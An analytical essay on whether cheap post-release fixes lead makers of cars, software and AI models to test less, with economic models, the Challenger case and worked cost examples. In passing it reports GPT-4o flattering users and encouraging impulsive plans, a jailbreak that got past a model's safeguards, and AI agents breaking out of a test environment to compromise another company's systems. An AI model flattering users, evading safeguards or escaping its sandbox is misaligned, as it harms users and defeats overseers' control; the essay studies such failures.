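# Risk compensation and moral hazard when products can be fixed cheaply after release

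## How fixing after release works, and why it might reduce care

A post-release fix is a change a maker makes to a product after release to remove a fault or limit its harm. It can partly replace pre-release testing, the work of finding and removing faults before the public can use the product. Most makers do some of both, in proportions that depend partly on what each costs. Thorough testing is worth the money when later fixes are expensive, but some of it starts to seem wasteful when they are cheap.

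When faults can be fixed cheaply after release, testing less beforehand may be a sensible saving for the maker, but it may also leave customers or strangers to live with the faults. Economists have modelled this question for software since at least 2003, and road-safety researchers studied a similar question about seat belts long before that. It now arises for AI models, which providers can often change overnight.

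### Recalls, patches and hosted services

In July 2025 Ford recalled 694,271 crossover SUVs in the United States because a fuel injector could crack and leak fuel into the engine compartment. The safety regulator estimated that 0.3% of them had the defect, Insurance Journal (2025) reported, which comes to about 2,000 cars. Ford expected to pay about $570 million. (Dividing that sum by the US count would overstate the cost per car, since it also covers the Kuga, a model sold abroad, according to Ford Authority's *Ford Fuel Injector Recall Will Cost $570 Million, Impact Kuga Too* (2025).)

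Recalls are expensive because somebody has to deal with each car. According to GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, the manufacturer writes to every owner by first-class mail and generally offers a free repair. In most recalls the owner then has to bring the car to a dealer, but no federal law requires it. Of the passenger vehicles recalled in 2018, dealers had repaired 69% within 15 months of a remedy becoming available. Even for the Takata air bags, which killed 27 people in the United States, manufacturers reached almost 80% only by contacting owners at least monthly and offering help like loaner cars and mobile repair. Completion rates for individual recalls ranged from 0% to 100% after eight quarters of reporting, according to the *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025 from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

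A patch is a software change that repairs a fault in a product already in use. Programmers write it once, and copying it costs almost nothing. Let $F$ be the cost of tracing a fault and designing the repair, $c$ the cost of applying the repair to one unit, and $N$ the number of units. The maker's bill is then roughly

$$F + cN$$

Fixing $N$ copies of a product costs $F + cN$, where $F$ is the cost of developing the fix and $c$ is the cost of applying it to each copy. For a car, $c$ includes parts and a mechanic's time, and across hundreds of thousands of cars the total is usually much larger than $F$. For a patch, $c$ is close to zero, so the cost per copy is about $F/N$ and falls as more copies are sold.

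Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) built an economic model on this difference in *Sell First, Fix Later*. Because the cost of patching is mostly fixed, a software vendor gains by releasing a buggier product early and patching it later, when more customers benefit from the patch. In their model, market size doesn't affect the quality of a physical good. Intuitively, selling twice as many cars doubles the repair bill along with the revenue. At comparable costs, the software monopolist ships more bugs than the maker of a physical good but spends more on support afterwards.

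The 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* reports that a monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. Customers lose something by waiting for a cleaner product. When the 2003 version adds a competitor, the firm that gives customers more value is the one whose product is worse on the day of release, because it arrives sooner and comes with better patching. A maker can therefore respond to cheap fixes by testing less and still be testing too much, so the model doesn't support the claim that cheap patches make vendors careless at society's expense. Whether this carries over to faults that hurt people other than the buyer is a separate question.

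A patch still has to be installed on each machine. Patch uptake, the share of affected systems on which a released patch has been installed, rises over time and may stall well short of 100%. Hosted services avoid this problem because the software runs on the provider's computers and customers use it over the internet, so one change updates it for everyone. Hosting may nevertheless make vendors less careful, even though a vendor that runs the software itself bears more of the cost when it breaks. In the model in *Patching the Cloud*, a research note on hosted software, the hosted vendor does best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and patching a smaller proportion of them than a vendor whose customers run the software themselves. The hosted vendor also earns more in the model.

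These categories are starting to overlap. Regulators told GAO that over-the-air software updates can repair a growing number of recalled vehicles. Motor1's *Ford Just Issued Its 90th Recall This Year* (2025) noted that in the Ford case, a software update to help the car detect a faulty injector served as a stopgap while the company worked on a final repair.

### What a provider can change in an AI model

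The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that developers adjust through training until the model produces useful output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes this process. Developers collect and clean a huge body of text and other data, then train a base model on it for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with examples and with rewards for good answers, alternating between training and tests until the results meet their specification. They then build the model into a system with an interface, tools and often filters that block harmful content, and release that system to the public. After release, they watch how people use it and keep updating it. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", in which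 performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

A developer's options for dealing with a fault found after release depend on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can change it directly. The quickest change is usually to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider places before each conversation. The provider can also add or retrain a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests or outputs it judges harmful. It can train the model further, which is the closest equivalent to an ordinary software patch. It can also replace the released version with an earlier one (a rollback), cut off particular users, or withdraw the model altogether.

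Providers often combine these methods. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised further changes to training, system prompts and guardrails. Updates were routine by then. ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had already had five major ones, according to Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models.

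Withdrawal is rarer, but it can be just as fast. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It announced the same day that it was disabling both for all customers (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a prompting technique that gets past a model's safeguards, and argued that this one was too narrow to justify a recall. It then trained a better classifier to block the technique. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, blocked requests now go to an older model, and the user receives a notice.

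None of this works for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run beyond the developer's control. OpenAI's model card for two such models, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), warns that determined attackers could retrain them for harm, and that OpenAI could not then add safeguards or revoke access. Websites that host the files can take them down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can continue to use it. The developer can still publish a corrected version, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that this helps only where people building on the model choose to adopt it. They conclude that developers should set stricter triggers for concern before an open release than for closed models, which can tolerate higher risk thresholds.

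At least one developer has taken more care because a release could not be undone. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's open-weight release to run more safety tests. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* (2025) quotes him as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". We would expect this if the prospect of an easy fix normally reduces testing, but it's weak evidence because Altman also said that this kind of release was new to the company, and novelty alone could explain the delay.

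### Cost, speed and completeness

"Cheap to fix" can mean that the fix costs the maker little, arrives quickly, or undoes the harm. These often don't go together, though people tend to assume they do.

The clearest example is a faulty update from CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on many corporate Windows computers. On July 19, 2024, it sent a file with 21 input fields to a program that expected 20, which crashed the machines that loaded it. CrowdStrike quickly undid the change at the source. *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* (2024), from the computer security non-profit CIS, puts the period of risk between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC; computers that checked for updates after that were fine. In those 78 minutes the update hit an estimated 8.5 million devices, Cybersecurity Dive reported, citing Microsoft. A machine stuck in a loop of restarts couldn't simply download the correction,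 so someone had to repair it by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), it took until July 29 to get about 99% of the affected software back online.

CrowdStrike afterwards added a check on the number of input fields and began sending updates through successive test groups before general release. Its own account doesn't establish that it had skipped these precautions because it could always reverse an update. CrowdStrike describes the feature as having gone through the standard development process, and four earlier updates of the same type had caused no trouble.

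A little arithmetic shows why the distinction matters. Call the time during which a fault can harm a given user that user's exposure window; it ends when the fix is in place *for that user*. Suppose the fault does harm at a steady rate $h$ per day, user $i$ has an exposure window of $T_i$ days, and repair or compensation later makes good a share $r$ of the damage. The harm that remains is

$$H = (1 - r)\,h\,(T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_N)$$

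Speed matters through the $T_i$, and completeness mostly through $r$. What the maker paid for the fix appears nowhere. For a computer that checked in with CrowdStrike at 05:30, $T_i$ was zero. For one that had checked in at 05:00 it lasted until a technician got to it. (A steady rate is a simplification, since a thief who copies a database does all the damage in one go, and then even a very fast fix can come too late.)

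Fixes can be incomplete in two ways. Some don't remove the fault, so people remain exposed to it. Ford's 2025 recall, for example, replaced two earlier recalls that had tried to deal with the same problem. Others remove the fault but don't undo the damage it has already caused. The GPT-4o rollback made the chatbot less flattering, but it didn't help anyone who had already acted on bad encouragement in the preceding days. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a short period exposed a great many people. The number harmed is unknown.

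A fix can also be fast but expensive. Withdrawing Fable 5 took Anthropic hours at most, but it cut off paying customers from a product they relied on. Maintaining the ability to fix a product also has costs. Anthropic stores Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can study and block jailbreaks, and says this policy has real costs in its dealings with them.

### The argument in four premises

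The worry about cheap fixes comes down to this:

1. Cheap fixes lower what a maker expects to lose by releasing a flawed product.
2. Makers respond by testing less or by releasing something riskier.
3. The fixes do not undo all the extra harm.
4. Much of that harm falls on others.

The first two premises depend on the cost to the maker, while the third depends on how quickly and completely the fix works. The word "cheap" can obscure this difference, because a fix can reduce the maker's costs to almost nothing and still leave most of the harm in place.

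Each of these premises can fail on its own. If makers test as much as before, cheap fixes are purely a gain. If they test less but the fixes undo the extra harm, society saves the cost of some testing. If harm remains and the maker pays for all of it, the maker has good reason to weigh it properly, though it may still misjudge the odds. The bad outcomes are called risk compensation, when people use up a protection's benefit by taking more risk, and moral hazard, when they take less care because someone else bears part of the loss.

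The last premise has some support in the case of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create, although it doesn't say how much. If the *Patching the Cloud* result applies to AI, making developers bear more might not restore the testing, since the vendor there bears a larger share of the losses and still ships more defects.

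The opposing claim is that release reveals faults that testing cannot. In AI, the best-known form of this claim is iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems and learning from each. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* uses this reasoning to argue that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". If this is right, a maker that tests less and releases sooner may do less harm in total.

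## Four explanations for reduced testing

A maker that tests less once fixes become cheap may be making a sensible saving or leaving others with the loss. It's also possible that nobody decided to test less, and tests lapsed because nothing had gone wrong for a while. In the last column below, "rise" means an increase over the harm before fixes became cheap.

| | Why testing falls | Who decides | Who bears the extra loss | Deliberate? | Must total harm rise? |
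|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational substitution | Fixing later costs less in total, counting everyone's costs | The maker | Anyone, but the maker counts it | Yes | No; total cost falls, harm can go either way |
| Risk compensation | A protection makes risk-taking less costly | Whoever has the protection | That party, bystanders or both | Often | Only if behaviour cancels more than the whole benefit |
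| Moral hazard | Someone else bears part of the loss | The maker | Partly customers, insurers or strangers | Usually | No, but total cost is higher than it could be |
| Normalisation of deviance | Earlier departures from a standard did no visible harm | A group, over many decisions | Often people outside the group | Each step is, the drift isn't | No; the danger grows, but harm may not appear for years |

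More than one of these explanations can apply to the same company. Rational substitution and moral hazard differ in whose losses the maker considers. Risk compensation is a response to a protection, whoever pays for it, and normalisation of deviance is a way of coming to believe that a risk is small. Some writers conflate these explanations. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening*, for example, gives moral hazard as another name for risk compensation.

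### Whose losses the maker counts

In an invented example, thorough testing of a program costs $5 million and lets 10 faults through, while light testing costs $2 million and lets 30 through. Light testing saves $3 million but releases 20 more faults, so it is worthwhile if each extra fault costs less than $150,000.

Before online patching, a fault that escapes testing costs the maker $200,000 to fix and does $50,000 of harm to users, a total of $250,000, so thorough testing is the better choice. Online patching cuts the maker's cost to $10,000 and, because fixes come sooner, halves the harm to $25,000. An escaped fault now costs the maker and users $35,000 in total. Light testing is then better, because testing, fixes and harm add up to $3.05 million, compared with $5.35 million under thorough testing.

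This is rational substitution because it takes everyone's costs into account, but users are still worse off than before patching unless the maker passes some of the saving on to them. The harm they suffer rises from $500,000 to $750,000 (30 faults at $25,000 each).

Moral hazard appears in this example when the faults are more serious and the maker pays for none of the harm. If each fault does $400,000 of harm without patching and $200,000 with it, the maker still tests thoroughly without patching, because its own repair bill of $200,000 per fault is above the $150,000 threshold. When patching cuts that bill to $10,000, the maker switches to light testing, although each escaped fault still costs $210,000 in harm and repairs. The total cost is then $8.3 million, $1.2 million more than with thorough testing.

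The maker in this second case never counted its users' losses, even when it tested thoroughly. Expensive repairs happened to protect them. Cheap fixes can therefore expose a moral hazard that was there all along, without creating one. In symbols, let $k$ be the maker's cost of fixing an escaped fault, $d$ the damage the fault does to others and $s$ the share of that damage the maker has to pay for. The maker compares the saving from lighter testing with

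$$k + s\,d$$

per extra fault, while the full cost is $k + d$. When $k$ is large, $s$ may not matter much. When $k$ is close to zero, nearly everything depends on $s$. In the example, the maker would go back to thorough testing if it bore at least 70% of the harm.

### Moral hazard and unseen care

By the late nineteenth century, insurers were using the phrase "moral hazard" for the tendency of insured people to take less care. *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, from the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute (PennLDI), recounts the exchange about medical insurance that brought the phrase into modern economics. In 1963 Kenneth Arrow asked why the market did not offer complete insurance against medical costs. Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that complete insurance might be a bad idea, because people use more medical care when they don't pay for it themselves. He called this a result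 "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior", since the cost of each patient's extra use is spread across everyone who buys the same insurance and no single patient has a reason to hold back. Arrow accepted the point.

Pauly's patients spend more once they are ill. Reduced testing is closer to making less effort to prevent an accident, which Vrolix (2006) calls *ex ante* moral hazard in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*.

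Moral hazard depends on hidden behaviour as well as on bearing only part of a loss. An insurer that could see how carefully each customer drove could charge careless drivers more. Healthcare Economist, summarising work by Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker, notes that people keep some incentive to protect themselves when insurers can measure precautions and price them. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) traces moral hazard to actions that the other party can't observe and so can't write into a contract.

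In one of Holmstrom's examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. The owner sees when the machine breaks down, but not how hard the repairman worked. A flat fee would give the repairman no reason to make an effort, so the owner ties pay to running time. That exposes the risk-averse repairman to bad luck, so the best available contract balances the incentive to work against this risk. In Holmstrom's numerical solution, the repairman puts in half the effort the owner could have secured by watching. For the same reason, accident insurance has a deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays first.

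Holmstrom also proves that any additional information about the hidden action, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. For software, the hidden action is testing. Buyers see crashes and patches but rarely know how long the maker spent looking for faults, so even a fairly crude published test record or outside audit could be useful.

Some moral hazard may be unavoidable. When an insurer can see only whether an accident happened, the insured person will normally take less care than is socially desirable. Arnott and Stiglitz point out that this alone doesn't prove a better arrangement exists, given what the insurer can know.

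The analogy with insurance is weakest when the person harmed has no contract with the company responsible. A car insurer can require a deductible in its contract with the driver. Someone whose data leaks from a hospital's faulty software probably never dealt with the company that wrote it, and has to rely on liability law or a regulator to give that company a reason to prevent leaks.

### Risk compensation and the offset fraction

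Road-safety researchers use "risk compensation" for drivers who respond to a safer car or road by driving less carefully. The offset fraction measures how much of the protection's benefit this cancels:

$$\text{offset fraction} = 1 - \frac{\text{actual fall in harm}}{\text{fall expected with behaviour unchanged}}$$

The offset fraction is 0 if behaviour doesn't change, 1 if the whole benefit disappears, and above 1 if harm rises. In the first version of the example, patching with unchanged testing would have cut users' harm from $500,000 to $250,000. Harm instead rose to $750,000, which counts as a fall of minus $250,000, so the offset fraction is 2. If the maker had relaxed its testing only a little and let 14 faults through, harm would have been $350,000 and the offset fraction 0.4.

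In the version with serious faults, the offset fraction is also 2. Harm was $4 million and would have fallen to $2 million, but it rose to $6 million. Light testing was a sensible saving in one case and a waste in the other, yet the offset fraction is the same in both because it measures how much safety people gave up and not what they got for it. The economist David Henderson made this point about cars on Econlib, where he wrote that being able to drive faster is itself a benefit because it saves time. For a software maker, the benefits are an earlier release and a smaller testing bill.

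The offset fraction also depends on whose harm is counted. Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety rules found fewer deaths among occupants but more among pedestrians, so the fraction would have been much lower for occupants alone than for everyone.

Theories differ on how much of a safety improvement people offset by taking more risk. In Peltzman's theory, drivers trade some of the extra safety for speed, and the amount has to be measured. Gerald Wilde's theory of "risk homeostasis" holds that people adjust their behavior until they feel as much risk as they are willing to accept, which Vrolix explains makes the offset virtually complete. Evidence of some compensation doesn't establish Wilde's much stronger claim.

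Compensation can be deliberate. Henderson describes slowing from about 65 or 70 mph to 55 because his daughter had to undo her seat belt to reach a book. OpenAI's delay of its open-weight release looks like the same behaviour in a company. But compensation need not be deliberate. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, fitted volunteers with an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks in laboratory tasks, even though the helmet had nothing to protect them from. This is only indirect evidence about how companies set testing budgets.

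James Hedlund's four conditions, which Vrolix reviews, suggest when to expect compensation: people have to notice the protection, feel its effect, have a motive to change and be free to do so. A software maker with cheap patches seems to meet all four. But the same review includes a hypothesis that gives less reason to expect compensation here. Drivers seem more likely to adapt to things that prevent accidents, like better brakes, than to things that only reduce injuries, like air bags, and a post-release fix is more like an air bag. However, the usual explanation for this difference is that drivers get no everyday feedback from an air bag, while a maker whose repair bills have fallen sharply gets plenty of feedback.

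### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch because rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had seen damage to the O-rings on earlier flights, and several argued the night before the launch against flying in the cold. The presidential commission's report suggested that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly broken rules and taken a risk.

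Vaughan began with the same assumption. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she found it was wrong as she worked through an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. The supposed violations turned out to comply with NASA's rules. For example, managers placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters in 1985 and then waived it before each remaining flight that year. The commission took "waive" to mean "ignore", but at NASA a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had carried out an extra review.

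Vaughan found the same sequence launch after launch. Engineers identified O-ring damage as a sign of possible danger, analysed it, and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The first decision set a numerical standard, the next successful flight made that decision a precedent, and over the years they accepted more and more erosion. Managers and engineers made these decisions together, including the engineers who later opposed the *Challenger* launch. She calls the result a mistake, not misconduct.

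Vaughan's explanation has three parts. Precedents built up a shared belief that the boosters were safe. NASA's working culture made compromises between cost, schedule and safety seem normal. And the organisation's structure hid how serious the problem was, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Everyone knew about the damage, but thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level of review shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the top. One booster manager told her that he spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on O-ring erosion, because boosters that sank cost money, while the erosion "didn't have serious economic consequences".

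The space shuttle flew 24 times without a disaster before *Challenger* was lost, but that record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each launch had a 4% chance of disaster, 24 launches in a row would still be safe about 38% of the time ($0.96^{24}$).

Cheap fixes could also weaken testing without anybody weighing costs, by making past releases look safer than they were. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers worked out what had gone wrong after each flight and tried to fix it, and NASA came to accept the risk because the fixes seemed to work. In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes mixed signals, in which a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, persuading engineers that they had understood the problem. A software team that patches a serious fault within an hour may likewise record the release as a success.

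### The same mechanisms in AI companies

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies show four mechanisms they find in *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes:

- *Production pressure*: competition between companies, and between the United States and China, leaves those who want to delay a release having to prove their case.
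- *False assurance from prior success*: each release without a catastrophe counts as evidence that both the model and the tests were sound.
- *Structural secrecy*: safety teams' findings may not reach or sway the people who decide on release.
- *Erosion of independent oversight*: companies define, run and enforce their own evaluations, much as Boeing employees did certification work that the aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

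The account is plausible, but much of the evidence for it is weak. The paper cites four works for its claim that the burden of proof has shifted, and three of them date from 2018 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. "Erosion" is also an odd word for oversight that had barely started. In the paper's recent example, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and compromised another company's systems. This shows that tests can go wrong, but not that a series of releases without incident had lowered anyone's standards.

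Barkett and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their argument. The full evidence for normalisation exists only after a disaster, so they can show that conditions in AI companies are consistent with it but not that it is happening. Resignations by safety researchers and revisions of safety policies also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. An AI model's failures are often hard even to define, unlike the erosion of an O-ring, which an engineer can measure. AI developers are more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues also treat companies and states as if they worked alike. They chose their three cases because investigators had documented them well, and such cases can show how drift leads to disaster but not how often it does.

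Vaughan could trace the drift because NASA had recorded what it accepted before each flight. Barkett and colleagues say AI has no mature standard, so current practice becomes the standard. If they're right, it's hard to say what an AI company is deviating from, except where it has published its own commitments.

### Hard cases

A firm that pays for all the harm its faults cause, and still tests less, isn't a case of moral hazard. If its estimates are right it is substituting rationally. It may also be compensating for risk, since harm can rise above what unchanged testing would have produced, but nobody else is left with the bill. (Paying for *all* harm is a demanding condition. A firm that would go bankrupt after a big accident doesn't meet it.)

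A game studio that plans a launch-day patch may not have reduced its testing. If it sends the disc to the factory six weeks before launch and spends those weeks fixing bugs, that work still counts as pre-release testing. A player who installs the patch before starting is never exposed to those bugs. A player without an internet connection is, however, and if the studio sent a poorer game to the factory because it expected to patch it, that player gets a worse game for the studio's convenience.

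A company may keep its testing constant but release a more capable product. Measuring testing hours would not reveal this change, but it is still risk compensation if the company made it because fixes are cheap, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster without paying less attention. A more capable product may also have more ways to fail, in which case the same hours cover a smaller share of them. Whether the trade is a good one depends on what the extra capability is worth and who suffers when the product fails.

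A team might also skip a test because its last three releases went well. Three good releases are very little evidence that the risk is low. A team would have three in a row 73% of the time if each release had a 10% chance of serious failure, and 97% of the time if the chance were 1%. If the team ran the test on those releases, the test may be why they went well. Skipping it looks like normalisation of deviance, particularly if the team's own rules require the test. A team would have a much better case for calling this rational substitution if it dropped a test after 200 releases in which the test caught nothing that cheaper tests missed.

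### Observations that would separate them

An experiment to detect moral hazard would hold the cost of fixing constant and change who bears the losses from faults. A maker that was ignoring other people's losses should test more when it has to bear them, while one that already counted them has no reason to change. Moving software onto the vendor's own computers isn't a clean experiment, because it also changes the cost of patching. If the problem was that outsiders couldn't see how carefully the maker tested, letting them see should also help. It would also be some evidence of moral hazard if a maker dropped tests for faults that hurt strangers and kept those for faults that hurt its revenue, but NASA's parachutes suggest that this can happen without anyone intending it.

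Under both rational substitution and risk compensation, the amount of testing should depend on the cost and speed of fixes, so a maker that loses the ability to patch should go back to testing more. The offset fraction shows whether behaviour has used up some of the protection, but separating the two explanations requires comparing total costs to see whether that was worthwhile. A maker that weighed everyone's losses should also have a dated estimate of the harm to outsiders from before the decision, and should change course if the estimate proves too low.

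Normalisation would look different because testing could decline even if the cost of fixing stayed the same. The decline would follow a series of releases without serious problems, and staff would justify each exception in writing by citing the previous one. An accident should restore the old standard, at least for a while, although NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* 17 years after *Challenger* for very similar organisational reasons.

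Barkett and colleagues propose comparing successive versions of AI companies' safety policies. If the companies are learning, changes should follow new safety information. If standards are drifting, changes should follow competitors' moves and the language should become more permissive. This test can use public documents, but it wouldn't separate drift from moral hazard. A company that knowingly relaxed its policy to keep up with a rival, expecting others to bear most of the harm, would leave much the same record. Distinguishing the two would require knowing whether the people who rewrote the policy believed that the risk had fallen.

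## When cheaper fixes justify less testing

If a maker pays for every loss caused by faults in its product, it can be rational to test less and rely more on fixes once they become cheap. We can use a small model to work out how much less the maker should test and what happens to users in the meantime.

### Deciding when to stop testing

Suppose a product contains $N$ faults when testing begins. Testers find a constant proportion of the remaining faults each week, so after $t$ weeks $Ne^{-bt}$ are left, where $b$ measures how fast testing works. Each week costs $w$, which covers the testers' pay and whatever the maker and its customers lose by waiting. Each fault that remains at release costs $f$ to fix and does harm $h$ before the fix is in place. (Here $N$ counts faults, not copies of the product, and $h$ is an amount of money per fault, not per day.) The total cost is

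$$C(t) = wt + Ne^{-bt}(f+h)$$

This model is only an illustration, but it belongs to an old line of work on when to release software. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting on Software*, cite a 1980 paper by Okumoto and Goel as an example of studies that pick the release date with the lowest maintenance cost. The assumption that testers find faults in proportion to the number remaining also comes from Okumoto and Goel. Later models added the sales a vendor loses by releasing late, which are included in $w$ here.

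One more week of testing costs $w$ and removes roughly $bNe^{-bt}$ faults, each of which would have cost $f+h$. Testing is worth continuing until these are equal, when the number of faults left is

$$Ne^{-bt^*} = \frac{w}{b(f+h)}, \qquad t^* = \frac{1}{b}\ln\frac{bN(f+h)}{w}$$

If the first formula gives a number larger than $N$, testing isn't worth starting.

Suppose a product has 100 faults and $b = 0.1$, so testers find about a tenth of the remaining faults each week. A week of testing costs $50,000, a fix after release costs $20,000, and each fault does $30,000 of harm before it is fixed. The best time to stop testing is after 23 weeks, when 10 faults remain. Another week would find about one more fault and save about $50,000, which is what the week costs. The ten remaining faults do $300,000 of harm.

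### Cheaper fixes and faster fixes

The table gives the best plan for this product as fixes become cheaper (lower $f$), faster (lower $h$), or both.

| | Cost of a fix, $f$ | Harm per fault, $h$ | Weeks of testing | Faults left | Total harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20,000 | $30,000 | 23.0 | 10.0 | $300,000 | $1.65m |
| Cheaper fixes | $2,000 | $30,000 | 18.6 | 15.6 | $469,000 | $1.43m |
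| Faster fixes | $20,000 | $10,000 | 17.9 | 16.7 | $167,000 | $1.40m |
| Cheaper and faster | $2,000 | $10,000 | 8.8 | 41.7 | $417,000 | $0.94m |
| Free fixes | $0 | $30,000 | 17.9 | 16.7 | $500,000 | $1.40m |
| Free and faster | $0 | $10,000 | 6.9 | 50.0 | $500,000 | $0.85m |

Cheaper fixes raise harm by more than half, while faster fixes reduce it by almost half. The maker's response is nearly the same in both cases, because its decision depends only on the sum $f+h$. The "faster fixes" and "free fixes" rows have the same testing times and total costs, but users suffer three times as much harm when fixes are free. The maker would therefore be indifferent between these two improvements, while its users would prefer faster fixes unless it compensated them in full.

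The bill for the leftover faults (fixes and harm together) is always $w/b$, or $500,000 here, as long as the maker does some testing. If each fault becomes half as expensive, the maker leaves twice as many. Harm is just the users' share of this fixed bill:

$$\text{harm} = \frac{w}{b}\cdot\frac{h}{f+h}$$

Lowering $f$ raises that share and lowering $h$ reduces it.

Faster fixes help users less than they would if testing stayed the same. With ten faults left, cutting the harm per fault from $30,000 to $10,000 would have saved $200,000. The actual saving is $133,000, so the offset fraction is one third. In general, the offset fraction for a faster fix is $h'/(f+h')$, where $h'$ is the new harm per fault. For a maker whose fixes already cost only $2,000, the same speedup has an offset fraction of 83%.

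When fixes are free, the fraction is 1. Users then bear the whole $500,000, and faster fixes don't reduce that harm until the maker has stopped testing. In the example, this happens when the harm per fault drops to $5,000. Below that, all 100 faults are in the released product and the maker has no testing left to cut, so users get the full benefit of even faster fixes. At $2,000 per fault, total harm is $200,000.

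The offset fraction doesn't apply to cheaper fixes, because a lower repair cost gives users no protection for less testing to offset. If testing had stayed at 23 weeks, harm to users would have stayed at $300,000.

Most of the money that cheaper fixes save doesn't depend on testing less. If testing stays at 23 weeks, fixing the same ten faults for $2,000 each saves $180,000. Cutting testing to 18.6 weeks saves another $223,000 but lets through 5.6 more faults, which cost $180,000, including $169,000 of harm to users. The net gain from testing less is therefore only about $43,000.

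That makes the reduction sensitive to errors in $h$. If each fault actually did more than about $37,700 of harm, a quarter above the maker's estimate, leaving testing unchanged would have been better. Estimating harm to within a quarter seems difficult for most software, and a maker that isn't confident it can do so has little case for making the full cut. The maker could also have overestimated the harm, however.

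### How realistic the numbers are

Strictly speaking, $f$ should be the *extra* cost of fixing a fault after release, since faults that testers find need fixing too. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no evidence that faults get harder to fix the longer they stay in a product, although many software engineers believe they do. If the same is true of faults found after release, programmers' extra effort contributes little to $f$, and much software may be closer to the "free fixes" rows than to the starting point. Faster patching would then mostly reduce testing and do little to reduce harm.

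But that assumption is doubtful. A later phase of a project isn't necessarily after release, and the effort spent resolving an issue doesn't include the cost of distributing the fix, answering customers' calls or repairing machines that can't start. For CrowdStrike, these must have cost far more than correcting the file.

The number of faults a product starts with affects how long the maker should test, but not how many faults it should leave at release. August and Niculescu reproduce figures for organisations at different levels of the Capability Maturity Model, a five-level scale of how well an organisation manages software development. Those at the lowest level averaged 7.5 defects per thousand lines of code, and those at the highest 1.05. With $b = 0.1$, a maker that started with seven times as many faults would test for about 20 weeks longer and then release with the same number. In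 practice the less well-managed maker may well be worse at testing too, in which case its $b$ is lower and it should release with more faults.

Better testing has a different effect from better fixing. If new tools double $b$ to 0.2, the best plan for the original product is to test for 15 weeks and leave 5 faults. Testing takes eight weeks less than before, and harm falls by half, to $150,000. Weeks of testing are therefore a poor measure of care, since a maker may have cut them because it found a faster way to test or because it now relies on fixing things later.

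The model also treats faults as interchangeable. Real testers find the easy ones first, so $b$ probably falls as testing goes on, which weakens the case for long testing of any kind. The harm per fault also depends on how many people use the product. In August and Niculescu's own model, a vendor loses customers' goodwill at a rate proportional to the number of faults times the number of users. A fault found soon after release, when few people have adopted the product, does less harm than one that remains until millions have.

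### Larger markets and earlier releases

The analysis so far has taken the cost of a fix as given. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, the vendor chooses both when to release and how much to invest in patching. The 2003 version calls these choices strategic complements, meaning that they reinforce each other, so more investment in patching makes an earlier release worthwhile.

An example much simpler than the published model shows why an earlier, buggier release suits a larger market. Suppose each customer loses 50 cents for every week of delay and $1 for every fault in the product, with 100 faults and $b = 0.1$ as before. Without patching, the best plan is to test for 30 weeks and leave 5 faults. If the vendor spends $300,000 on a patching system that cuts the loss from each fault to 40 cents, the best plan is then to test for 21 weeks and leave 12.5 faults.

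Each customer gains $4.58 from the switch. The total gain is $45,800 with 10,000 customers, which doesn't justify the expense, but $458,000 with 100,000 customers, which does. So the vendor with the larger market releases nine weeks earlier, with more than twice as many faults.

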